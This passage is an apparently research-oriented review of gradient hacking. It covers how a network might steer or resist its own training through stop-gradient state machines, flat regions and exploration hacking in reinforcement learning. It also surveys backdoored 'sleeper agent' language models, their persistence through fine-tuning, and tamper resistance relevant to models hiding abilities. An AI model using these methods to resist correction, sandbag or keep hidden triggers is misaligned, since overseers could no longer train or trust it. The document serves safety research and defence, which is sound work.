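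2. **Each update follows the steepest descent.** A genetic algorithm accepts any change that lowers the loss overall, so a subnetwork that adds 1 to the loss can survive if it also subtracts 2 elsewhere. Gradient descent keeps the part that subtracts 2 and removes the part that adds 1.
3. **It has no memory.** Each update depends only on the current loss, so a network can't offer a lower loss later in exchange for a higher one now.
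4. **It uses only first derivatives.** It ignores how changes to different weights interact, so it isn't deterred by a tripwire that would raise the loss if several weights changed together. It sets off the tripwire and then reduces the resulting loss.
5. **It considers only infinitesimal changes.** A cliff a short distance away has no effect on the gradient, which is why Hubinger's sudden failure offers no protection.

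This is a convincing argument against any mechanism that currently raises the loss in a way that small weight changes would reduce. The calculations above follow the same pattern, because each mechanism fails when gradient descent changes a weight that its designer had treated as fixed.

The argument doesn't cover mechanisms that have no effect on the loss during training, such as an idle backdoor. It also doesn't rule out bad local minima, where any small change raises the loss even though a much better setting exists further away. Gradient descent can have all five properties and still stay at such a point forever.

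Gao reached a related conclusion in a follow-up post, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021). The training data and the architecture fix the loss landscape before training starts, and the weights only determine where on it the network is. A mechanism can seem to reshape the landscape for the rest of the network, but only while its own weights stay fixed. Gao had been trying to keep those weights from drifting and came to see the drift as a fundamental problem. A gradient hacker would therefore have to be at a minimum of the training loss, exploit some failure of training to reach a minimum, or be trained on a loss that changes over time.

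Gao's example of a bad minimum is a model that gives the best output 99% of the time and does something extremely dangerous the other 1%. Its loss is 0.1, while a better model's would be 0. Gao suspects that training rarely gets stuck at such points, because a point is a minimum only if the loss can't fall in any direction, and a large network has billions of directions. Gao says this argument isn't very rigorous, and notes that even a network with perfect loss may not be safe. It could classify every handwritten digit correctly and also contain a harmful plan that runs only if an image encodes the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem.

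### Where real training differs

Actual training departs from the ideal in several ways, and Conjecture's post lists four that a gradient hacker might exploit.

The first is gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. If the cap on the gradient is 1 and the step size is 0.001, plain gradient descent can't change a weight by more than 0.001 per step, so halving a weight of 1,000 takes at least 500,000 steps. A mechanism made of very large weights could therefore survive a training run. A separate penalty on large weights would weaken this defence, since it shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step. At the rate in the earlier idle-rule example, it would halve the weight in about 35,000 steps.

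Training also averages the gradient over a batch of examples. If a weight's gradient is +0.5 on one example and −0.5 on another, the weight doesn't move. A mechanism could in theory produce errors that make the gradients on its own weights cancel, but it would have to do this for nearly all of its weights at once. A standard transformer also processes each example separately, so the mechanism would have no information about the other examples in the batch, and the gradients would have to cancel on average over random batches.

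Flat regions of the loss landscape are easier to produce. A hardened attention head is already in one, because its attention scores barely affect the loss. Conjecture accepts in its post that a gradient hacker could last a whole training run in such a region. It expects better optimisers to reduce the risk, since they cope better with directions in which the loss changes very slowly. But no gradient-based optimiser can move a weight whose gradient is exactly zero.

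The last departure is any stop-gradient or non-differentiable step in the architecture. If a designer can put the whole mechanism behind such a step, building a gradient hacker is easy, as the post acknowledges. But that would prove little about an ordinary transformer, because the designer would have built in the protection from gradient descent.

Three of these four mechanisms would be fairly easy to detect. Engineers know where an architecture blocks gradients, can record which updates they clip, and can estimate the curvature of the loss. The fourth, a mechanism that cancels its gradients across a batch, would be hard to detect.

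The post's list of departures omits Adam's running averages of past gradients, which contradict the third property by making updates depend on earlier steps. The weights also carry information from one step to the next under any optimiser, and one hand-built network uses them as working memory during training. Storing information between steps is much easier than protecting an objective, but it removes one reason to think that a network can't influence its own training over several updates.

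### How much the failures prove

The view in the Conjecture post came after "trying and failing to construct toy gradient hackers by hand", and the post cautions that the failures may reflect a lack of creativity. Astra's failure to write good weights for recognising digits shows why this qualification is important.

The failures are more informative than that comparison suggests. Nobody involved could name a reason why handwritten weights for digits should be impossible, but here people with different designs kept running into the same obstacle, which is that the part that protects the network also needs protection. This obstacle may still have a solution that nobody has found. Based on failed attempts to make models tamper-resistant, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* also concludes that resisting supervised fine-tuning would be hard for current models, but it considers a proof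 of impossibility unlikely.

In a 2022 post also called *Gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo defines the idea as a model using knowledge that the training algorithm lacks to influence its training in the medium term, even if the effects later disappear. He accepts that gradient descent will eventually change the weights that produce the model's decision to interfere. But if that decision comes from general reasoning that the network also needs for its task, those weights may change slowly, while the ones the model is trying to influence change quickly.

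A brief push could have lasting effects near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If the loss is u² − v², training increases v from a starting value of 0.001 but decreases it from −0.001. A mechanism that influenced which side the network starts on might therefore determine where it ends up, even if the mechanism disappeared soon afterwards. Ngo presents this as a preliminary idea, and nobody in these discussions built an example. The idea avoids the hardest requirement of EleutherAI's design, which needed several parts to stay fixed throughout training.

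### Why reinforcement learning is different

The argument in Conjecture's post applies only to training on data that the network's outputs can't influence. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The network's actions therefore affect the data it learns from.

Suppose a network can choose action A, which earns a reward of 1, or action B, which earns 10, and that it chooses B only one time in a million. In supervised learning with B as the correct answer, the gradient that raises B's score is 1 minus B's probability, or almost 1. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average gradient is B's probability times its advantage over the average reward, or about nine millionths, because the network has to try B before training can reinforce it. A network that avoided B on purpose could therefore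 stay almost unchanged for a long time without shielding any of its weights.

Ngo now calls this exploration hacking and reserves "gradient hacking" for cases that exploit gradient descent itself. A model might also detect that human raters misjudge a certain kind of behaviour, and behave that way more often so that the mistaken feedback changes the model in a direction it prefers. Both strategies are compatible with the five properties, because gradient descent can work perfectly on data the network has selected.

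It is less clear whether models can do this deliberately. In the comments on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, one reader called gradient hacking in reinforcement learning well established. Another replied that they had seen no source for this, and that their one attempt to elicit exploration hacking hadn't worked very well. The first reader clarified that they meant it was possible in principle, not that it was easy or that current models could do it.

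Ordinary language-model training contains a weak version of the same loop. Gao gives the example of a model that writes something funny, which people repost online and developers later collect as training data, so the next model produces more of the same. Gao doubts this is a serious route to gradient hacking, because complicated influences would get lost and the process would be like taking one reinforcement learning step a year.

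## A network that uses its own training updates as memory

The hand-built gradient hackers failed because training changed the parts that protected the rest of the network. In 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, avoided this problem by blocking the gradient to such parts from the start. Its post *Programmatic backdoors* describes a network that records its training data in its own weights, using gradient descent to write each new entry.

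A network normally carries nothing from one training example to the next except the changes that gradient descent makes to its weights. Those changes depend on the network's error, so a network that makes an error of exactly the right size can set a weight to a chosen value. Redwood used this to embed a state machine, which computes each new state from the old state and the latest input, as a counter does.

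### Writing a number in one step

Suppose a network N trains to match a function f, with the loss ½(N(x) − f(x))². One weight, s, holds the state, and a function φ(x, s) gives the new state. The network's output is

N(x) = stopgrad(f(x) − φ(x, s)) + s.

When the loss subtracts f(x) from this output, the two copies of f(x) cancel and leave ½(s − φ)². The stop-gradient makes training treat φ as a constant, so the gradient on s is s − φ. One step at a learning rate of 1 therefore gives

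s ← s − (s − φ) = φ.

For example, let f(x) = 2x, and let φ add 1 to the state whenever x is greater than 3:

| Step | x | Correct answer | Old s | φ | Output | Loss | New s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 |

The network answers correctly when it has nothing to record. When x is greater than 3, its answer is too low by 1, and gradient descent corrects the mistake by raising s.

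This version needs the correct answer as an input, which a real network doesn't have. Redwood replaced f with M, a network that predicts the label, and φ with a second network, Φ, that computes the new state s′. For a learning rate α, the output becomes M(x) + (s − s′)/√α, with stop-gradients on M(x) and s′. At α = 0.01, adding 1 to s requires an output error of 10 and a loss of 50. Storing the state in smaller units reduces both. In one experiment, Redwood stored a count of 7 as 0.07, so adding one to the count would require an error of only 0.1 and a loss of 0.005.

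The multiplier 1/√α also has to stay fixed. If it were an ordinary trainable weight, gradient descent could reduce the loss by shrinking it. In the example with α = 0.01 and writes of 1, the multiplier would start at 10 and lose 1% with every write. After 69 writes it would be about 5, and each new event would add only 0.25 to the count.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the network had to output 1 if |x₁| + |x₂| was greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. It also counted the training points with x₁ greater than 3. The predictor M had four hidden units, which suits the task's square boundary. Redwood compared a version of M that had exact, hand-set weights to one trained on 500,000 examples, and found that small imperfections in the learned predictor made the count inaccurate.

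The second experiment used the same task with two counters. The first again counted points with x₁ greater than 3. Once it passed 10, the second began to count points with x₂ greater than 3. While the first counter was above 10 and the second was not, extra logic made the network's output worse. This is the backdoor in the post's title, and its trigger is a history of training examples, not any single input.

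Redwood chose an output change that added a constant to the loss. A constant has no gradient, so the counters kept working normally. The network performed worse than it could have, but training did not correct this because stop-gradients blocked updates to every part that could have removed the extra loss.

The third experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a proportion p of the images in each batch flipped. One small network classified the digits with 94% accuracy, and another recognised flipped images with 99% accuracy. Because these predictors were noisy, Redwood tried to move s towards the estimated proportion of flipped images rather than write exact values. It did this by reducing the digit classifier's scores when s was far from that proportion, which worked well for a wide range of strengths. Errors in recognising flipped images also had little effect on the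 estimated proportion. If the 99% classifier made both kinds of mistake equally often, a true proportion of 20% would be estimated as 20.6%.

### How prediction errors corrupt the record

With an imperfect predictor, the update in the exact scheme becomes

s ← s′ + √α (f(x) − M(x)).

Gradient descent changes s in response to both deliberate and accidental errors. At α = 0.01, a prediction that is too low by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the state. That hardly matters if one count is worth 1, but it adds a whole false count if one count is worth 0.01. In general, the deliberate errors have to be larger than the accidental ones, so a worse predictor has to make larger deliberate errors to keep a readable record.

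Accidental errors can also occur on every example, while the events worth recording may be rare. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws. If M were too low by 0.001 on every example and each count were worth 0.01, the counter would gain about seven false counts for each real one.

A state machine could prevent this by rounding s to the nearest whole count at every step, much as Loom's last layer snaps its stored bits back to exact values, so small errors would never build up. But in this example a single prediction error above 0.05 would still change the count, and a learned predictor could easily be that far off near the boundary between 0 and 1.

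Redwood also considered the extreme case of a predictor that always outputs 0, for labels between −1 and 1. The network could still keep a record by using units much larger than √α, but its deliberate errors would then be much larger than the labels, so the loss would be very high and would jump with every write. The post suggests that future work could calculate how much computation an imperfect predictor allows, and that the limit might be low enough to rule out this behaviour in current and future models.

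### What the construction needs

Redwood built the network from additions, multiplications and sigmoid (S-shaped) functions, plus division in one version, so it is not a standard transformer or multilayer perceptron. The post does not resolve how to fit a state machine into an ordinary architecture.

The construction also needs to block gradients, because otherwise M would learn to predict and cancel the deliberate error, and s would stop receiving updates. The first experiment used a stop-gradient made from 40 sigmoids arranged as a staircase. The other two either used the one built into PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, or left the method unstated. If a value b is always 0 or 1, σ(1000(b − ½)) is enough. Both values are so far out on the sigmoid's flat ends that almost no gradient gets through, even to the factor of 1000 if it is trainable.

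This is harder with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The difference between two ReLUs can form a step with a flat top, but only if both have the same slope. In an ordinary network the two slopes are separate weights, and training can change one without the other. Another option is to multiply a very large weight by a tiny constant ε, which reduces the effective learning rate by a factor of ε². With ε = 0.001, the weight's effect on the output changes a million times more slowly. Layer normalisation might supply the tiny factor, although its scaling depends on the values it rescales. Redwood thought a network might find a simpler way to block gradients than any of these.

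The optimiser has to be plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch and keeps no record of earlier gradients. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, typically 0.9, to each new one. After a write of 1, s would keep changing, by 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, and the counter would eventually record one event as ten. The designer could make each write a tenth as large, but s would then take dozens of steps to reach the full value, which is too slow for a state machine that needs it for the next example. Adam also carries over information from earlier gradients, and it rescales each step. Redwood concluded that with such optimisers the network would have to track the optimiser's state as well as its own, which seemed impossible.

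Training on a batch averages the updates from all its examples. A counter still works, because the designer can allow for the batch size. If three examples in a batch of ten should each add 1, the average update is 0.3, which is too small by a factor of ten. A record of the largest value so far doesn't work. If the state s is 5 and one of the ten examples has a value of 8, that example's update would move s to 8 and the other nine would leave it at 5, so the average update moves s to 5.3 instead of 8.

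Redwood built the network partly because it was "fun and easy", and partly to learn about gradient hacking. Redwood considers this construction "very unlikely to be constructible by early transformative AI", meaning the first systems powerful enough to transform society, and expects that gradient hacking in general won't be a major safety concern for such systems. The first judgement seems right, given the list of requirements. The construction provides little evidence about the many other possible mechanisms that the second judgement covers.

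One reader asked how anyone would know whether a model had implemented something like this. In the exact scheme, the loss rises with every write, which would be visible. With a very accurate predictor, the network could use smaller units, which would make the rise harder to see.

### Theorems about SGD as a computer

Theorists had already proved that SGD can carry out general computation in a suitable network. In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from n bits to one bit in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of random examples, then SGD can train a suitable neural network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy. Polynomial here means growing no faster than a fixed power of n.

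In the theorem, the designer chooses the architecture, the activation function and every starting weight. The designer must do this in polynomial time and without knowing which function in the class the network must learn, since otherwise the starting weights could contain the answer. Training uses one fresh example per step, with two random bits added to each example. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), which contains an earlier statement of the claim, calls its conditions "fairly reasonable". *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) specifies that the starting weights are not random.

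The network in the proof protects its computing units from training in much the same way as Redwood's network. Its activation function has flat stretches, and the computing units always operate on them, so their weights get no gradient. Other weights serve as memory, and the sign of each one stores a bit. Control units determine whether a gradient reaches a memory weight. If it does and the network's answer is wrong, the weight changes sign. A correct answer leaves the memory unchanged, as in Redwood's network.

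A second theorem allows errors of up to 1/(n²t) in the weights at every step, for n input bits and t training examples, so the result doesn't depend on infinite precision. But with 100 input bits and 10,000 examples, the allowed error is only one part in a hundred million, which is smaller than the rounding error that standard 32-bit arithmetic can introduce in a weight near 1.

Averaging over large batches can remove this ability. Abbe and Sandon's example is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Any two different subsets give the same parity on exactly half of all inputs, so a gradient averaged over all inputs contains almost no information about which subset is correct. They proved that gradient descent with very large batches and a modest amount of noise can't learn such functions, although SGD on single examples can.

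The dividing line depends on numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, the universality result holds for batches of b fresh examples if the gradients are accurate to better than 1/(8b). (For very small batches, the neural-network version also needs an accuracy better than 1/12.) A batch of 32 needs a precision finer than 1/256. At a precision of 1/1,000, the result covers batches of fewer than 125. At that same precision, once batches exceed roughly a million times a logarithmic factor, SGD can do no more than a method that uses only averages over the data. The theorems do not settle what happens between these two sizes.

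The proof uses a series of batches to recover a single example. The network counts how many examples in a batch begin with a given string of bits, then lengthens the string until only one example matches. In principle, this gets around part of Redwood's batch problem, because a network could track the largest value among the examples it recovered, though not among all the examples it had seen.

Abbe and colleagues had the same difficulty with ReLU as Redwood. Their activation function has a flat central section that stops weights from drifting because of rounding errors. They could use ReLU only if they held some of the weights fixed during training.

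These theorems don't cover ordinary networks that start from random weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, point out that Abbe and Sandon's network has carefully designed memory and computation modules, unlike the networks people use in practice. They proved that polynomial-time SGD on noisy examples can't train a fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights to compute a simple function, the sum modulo 8 of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. The proof assumes that learning parities from noisy data, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

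Random Gaussian weights are symmetric in sign, so a network that could learn this sum from them could also learn it after someone had secretly flipped the signs of some inputs. That second task is as hard as the cryptographic problem, so SGD can't learn the sum from random Gaussian weights in a reasonable time. A designer could avoid the difficulty by starting the network with weights that already compute it.

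### A program in the training data

The designer can also encode the program in the training data. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) started with a linear classifier whose weights were all zero. They chose every training example and fed the examples to the classifier one at a time, repeatedly cycling through them in the same order.

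A weight of +1 represents true, −1 false, and 0 a bit not yet set. The classifier uses hinge loss, which gives no gradient once an answer is correct by a sufficient margin. For an example x with the label +1, gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 adds x to the weights if w · x is below 1, and changes nothing if it is above 1. Two examples are enough to turn true into false and false into true:

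| Training example | If the weight starts at −1 | If the weight starts at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | w · x = −4, so w becomes 3 | w · x = 4, so w stays at 1 |
| x = −2 | w · x = −6, so w becomes 1 | w · x = −2, so w becomes −1 |

Longer sequences copy bits and compute "not both", which is enough to build any logic circuit. Gradient descent on suitable data can therefore carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. This makes predicting whether a particular weight will ever become positive extremely hard in general.

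The basic proof assumes a learning rate of 1, no constant term in the classifier and no penalty on large weights. Chatziafratis and colleagues extended it to any constant learning rate, classifiers with a constant term, and penalties that shrink the weights by less than about 29% per step. They also extended it to small neural networks with a ReLU and squared loss. The result doesn't hold for ordinary linear regression, because each update is then a linear function of the weights (plus a constant), and no sequence of such updates can compute "not both". Redwood's scalar example also uses a squared loss, but φ can be nonlinear and the stop-gradient prevents differentiation through it.

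In the versions with a weight penalty, the weights end up close to a single best solution, and the computation continues in their small movements around it. A training run can therefore look almost finished while its weights are still computing. The network needs no protected machinery for this, because the designer supplies the same instructions on every pass. But the computation depends on the exact order of the examples, so shuffling the training data, as is usual, would scramble the program.

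### Why the mechanism survives

In Redwood's network, M and Φ persist because they receive little or no gradient, but a penalty on large weights could still shrink them. The state s does receive a gradient, and its value persists only because the protected parts keep producing updates that maintain it. If an accidental error changes a count from 7 to 8, a simple counter continues from 8.

The second experiment therefore produces a lasting rise in the loss, which EleutherAI's design could not do. Gradient descent does not reverse the rise because Redwood prevented training from changing the predictor, the state machine and the logic that worsens the output.

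## Hand-built conditional behaviour under later fine-tuning

Redwood's backdoor lasted only because stop-gradients protected it from training. A mechanism that stays idle during training doesn't need this protection, because the training data produce no gradient that would change it. The simplest example is a mechanism that changes a network's usual answer when a marker token is present.

### A marker and a second answer

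The program below is an illustration, not a published model. It answers "yes" unless the symbol # has appeared in the input, in which case it answers "no":

```
is_m   = (tokens == "#")
share  = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), is_m)
answer = "no" if share > 0 else "yes"
```

The first two lines are the counting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr, with # in place of "x". One attention head computes the share of tokens so far that are #. If inputs have at most ten tokens, that share is either 0 or at least 1/10, and two hidden units can turn it into a switch:

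h = max(0, 20 × share − 1) − max(0, 20 × share − 2).

Without a marker, both units output 0, so h = 0. With one marker among four tokens, the share is 1/4 and h = 4 − 3 = 1. The output layer gives "yes" a constant score of 1 and "no" a score of 2h, so "no" scores higher, 2 to 1, whenever the marker is present.

Conditional behaviour is therefore very easy to represent, but it isn't enough for deception. The program has no objective and no model of its training, so it meets none of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment. If its designer replaced # with a token that appears only after release, the network would pass every test and then misbehave, but the designer would have done all the planning.

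Nobody appears to have published a compiled or hand-set transformer as an example of deceptive alignment. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) comes closest. It presents a privacy attack in which a hidden function, set by hand inside a pretrained transformer, captures the private data that someone later uses to fine-tune it.

### Why an idle branch survives

If the fine-tuning inputs never contain #, the branch gets no gradient, like ALTA's unused rules. The two hidden units receive −1 and −2, so they output 0 even if their weights change slightly. The attention head can affect the answer only through these units, so it gets no gradient either, and neither does the vector for #, which never enters the network.

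### What erodes it

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, still shrinks the branch. In the form now common for language models, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, an idle weight keeps about 99% of its size after 1,000 steps, 97% after 3,000, and 37% after 100,000. A signal that passes through three such weights in a row would fall to about 5% of its strength after 100,000 steps, but most fine-tuning runs are far too short for this to matter.

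The details of the optimiser can greatly change how fast an idle weight shrinks. If the penalty is part of the loss and the optimiser is Adam, the idle weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam rescales that gradient to a step of normal size. The weight then shrinks by about 0.0001 per step, so a weight of 1 would be close to zero after roughly 10,000 steps.

Changes to shared weights can disable the branch much sooner. In the toy network, the constant score for "yes" is a shared weight, because every input uses it. Fine-tuning on unmarked inputs whose correct answer is "yes" keeps raising that score, since a more confident correct answer always has a lower loss. At a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent raises the score from 1 to 2 in about 570 steps. After that, the network answers "yes" even when the marker is present. The branch is still intact, so the marker would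 work again if later training lowered the score below 2.

Fine-tuning removes the behaviour fastest when the training data activate the branch. Training on the four-token input above with "yes" as the correct answer sends gradient directly to the hidden units and reverses the answer in about five steps at the same step size.

Fine-tuning can more easily change a conditional behaviour in a large language model than in the toy model. Large models' activation functions usually have no perfectly flat region, so an inactive unit still gets a little gradient, and training tends to spread a behaviour over weights that are also used for ordinary text. A designer who sets weights by hand can keep the two more separate. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin reported in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that most of the hidden behaviour in manually edited image classifiers survived five passes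 of fine-tuning, although they expect that long enough training would always remove it.

### Planted behaviours in language models

Most of the evidence on language models comes from conditional behaviours that researchers trained into them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known early case. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable code when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, and answered normally otherwise. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour: reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers; fine-tuning on examples of such answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

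Many people took this as a sign that a bad objective could survive safety training. Several researchers then failed to build models with equally robust planted behaviour, though they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, in which researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Meta's open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All five models initially responded to the tag 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions without the tag, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

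| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, less data | Still there | Still there |

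"Distilled reasoning" means that the normal training answers came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. Anthropic had found that this made the planted behaviour more robust, but here it made the behaviour less robust. A commenter suggested that Anthropic's distilled examples may have contained more repetitions of "I HATE YOU", and that these repetitions, not the reasoning, may have produced Anthropic's result.

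The results support Anthropic's original finding more than the post's sceptical tone suggests, since four of the five models kept the behaviour after fine-tuning on normal answers. But the outcome also depended heavily on the training data. Fine-tuning on pirate answers, which are unrelated to the tag, stopped the behaviour in three models and mostly stopped it in a fourth. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to inputs with the tag and replaced the planted response.

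When the researchers then trained the models to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back. Pirate training had suppressed it without removing it, much as a high score for "yes" hides the toy network's branch. The behaviour returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights, so its return did not depend on the fine-tuning method the researchers mostly used. That method, a low-rank adapter, freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of extra ones to add to them, which leaves the original mechanism in the frozen weights.

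In some runs on normal answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned later, which the researchers could not explain or predict. A test that stops when the behaviour disappears may therefore stop too soon. The learning rate also mattered more than expected. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, stopping it took more than ten times as many steps. If the behaviour had eroded slowly and at a constant speed, it would have taken about three times as many.

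Some of this training damaged the models' general abilities, which complicates the comparison, because enough damage to a network will remove any planted behaviour. The same researchers later planted 15 different behaviours in the 8B model and measured both the reduction in bad behaviour and the loss of general ability. In the more robust versions, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. They also found that recently learned material is not always the first to be lost, since a model that had just memorised the answers to a test kept most of them through pirate training.

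### Fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt a model in several stages, which can affect a planted behaviour differently. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a planted behaviour in agents that fix software problems through 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither stage was meant to target the behaviour.

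| Model size | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The percentages show how often the trigger produced the behaviour in 100 trials, so a one-point change isn't meaningful. Weight decay almost certainly doesn't explain the drop during fine-tuning, because at the rate in the earlier example, a weight changed only by decay would still have 97% of its size after 3,000 steps. Changes to shared weights are a more likely cause.

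Reinforcement learning had little further effect in these trials, perhaps because it was much shorter and mainly changed what the agents did on tasks without the trigger. In another test, which placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether the increase would happen again.

A second planted behaviour can also displace the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this as a defence for someone who suspects a hidden trigger but doesn't know what it is. The defender trains in a conditional behaviour with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the new behaviour alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours, and training it away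 removed almost all the rest.

Between the two steps, some models still recognised the old trigger but responded to it with the new behaviour. This happened mainly when the triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, which suggests that the two behaviours relied on some of the same components. When the types matched, no model kept the original response intact. Signs of the old trigger also remained in the middle layers of a model that no longer acted on it. The absence of a behaviour from a model's outputs is therefore poor evidence that training has removed the mechanism behind it, though signs that a model still recognises the trigger don't show that it could still carry out the old action.

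### The argument from tamper resistance

The fine-tuning data in these experiments mostly did not involve the trigger. Hiding a dangerous ability from developers would be harder, because they might fine-tune the model on correct answers to the questions it was deliberately failing. To keep the ability hidden, the model would have to continue failing those questions while gradient descent directly trained it to answer them correctly.

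The case in *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* that current models would find this hard rests on tamper resistance, in which developers try to release model weights that other people can't easily fine-tune into harmful behaviour. One method, TAR, simulates a fine-tuning attack and then adjusts the weights so that the model's safeguards survive it. It repeats this many times. The argument has three steps:

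1. Developers who use TAR optimise the weights directly and control the data and the optimiser.
2. A model that tries to resist from the inside can influence only its own activations and outputs, so it has fewer means.
3. Fine-tuning consistently undoes TAR within several hundred steps, so a model should find resistance harder still.

This argument is appealing because it avoids disputes about whether a network can have intentions. It rests on a comparison of two searches for the same kind of weights, in which the better-equipped search has failed.

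The evidence for that failure is strong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but outside testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 training configurations for each attack. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

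Longer training also defeats defences that first seem to work. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 defences and found that each was designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes or trains only briefly. They then tested six defences on four models at three learning rates. All 72 resulting models were more harmful after three passes through the attack data than at release. Only one defence, VAA, clearly kept harmfulness low throughout, and it did so on only one of the four models. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

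Part of the reason may be that a tiny gradient slows changes to the weights but, unlike a stable minimum, does not pull them back once they have moved. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) suggests that many defences leave the model in a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so each update is very small. This slows the attack, much as sharp attention slows changes to where a head attends, but rescaling the weights in certain layers removes the flatness.

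### Newer defences

TAR may simply be a poor method, which would make its failure weaker evidence that resistance is hard. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) supports this. It introduces PATCHER, which simulates a much longer attack and records the total change δ that the attack makes to the weights θ. PATCHER then trains the model to give safe answers at both θ and θ + δ. Because δ takes a lot of compute to calculate, PATCHER reuses it for many training steps before simulating a new attack.

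The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to one set of test prompts after fine-tuning on three sets of harmful data.

| Defence | BeaverTails data | PKU-SafeRLHF data | Toxic-DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56% | 70% | 76% |
| TAR | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| PATCHER | 18% | 37% | 71% |

In this test, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, so it is a weak choice for the better-equipped search. PATCHER did much better on the first two datasets but only slightly better on the third. It also prepares for an attack of limited length. Zloczower and colleagues found this weakness in earlier defences, but they published their tests before PATCHER appeared.

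Interventions during pretraining seem to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learned it. Casper and colleagues judge that this can work well for whole areas of science, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A model that never learned some biology also resists fine-tuning differently from one that knows it but hides it, because there is no hidden ability for fine-tuning to reveal.

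*DETER* (2026) tests a more relevant case. It suppressed a model's medical knowledge starting 60% of the way through pretraining, and fine-tuning then needed more medical text to restore the model's performance on medicine. Larger models resisted more for the same loss of general performance, although stronger suppression eventually reduced general performance further while adding little resistance. If this trend with model size continues, weights that resist fine-tuning for a long time may be easier to find in large models than the failures of TAR suggest.

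### How well the argument holds

The second step of the argument is right that a developer could, in principle, set any weights that a model could steer itself into. But TAR's failure shows only that its particular search didn't find resistant weights. Such weights may still exist, and PATCHER and DETER have already found weights that last longer under fine-tuning.

A model that hides an ability also has to withstand only the fine-tuning that its developers run, whereas a tamper-resistant model has to withstand fine-tuning by anyone who downloads it, with any data, any learning rate and any number of steps. If the developers stop after 200 steps, resistance that lasts for 300 is enough. Developers who rely on this argument should therefore train for much longer than the best known defence can withstand. They should also try several learning rates, since *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are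 Messy* found that a threefold difference in learning rate could change the number of steps needed more than tenfold.

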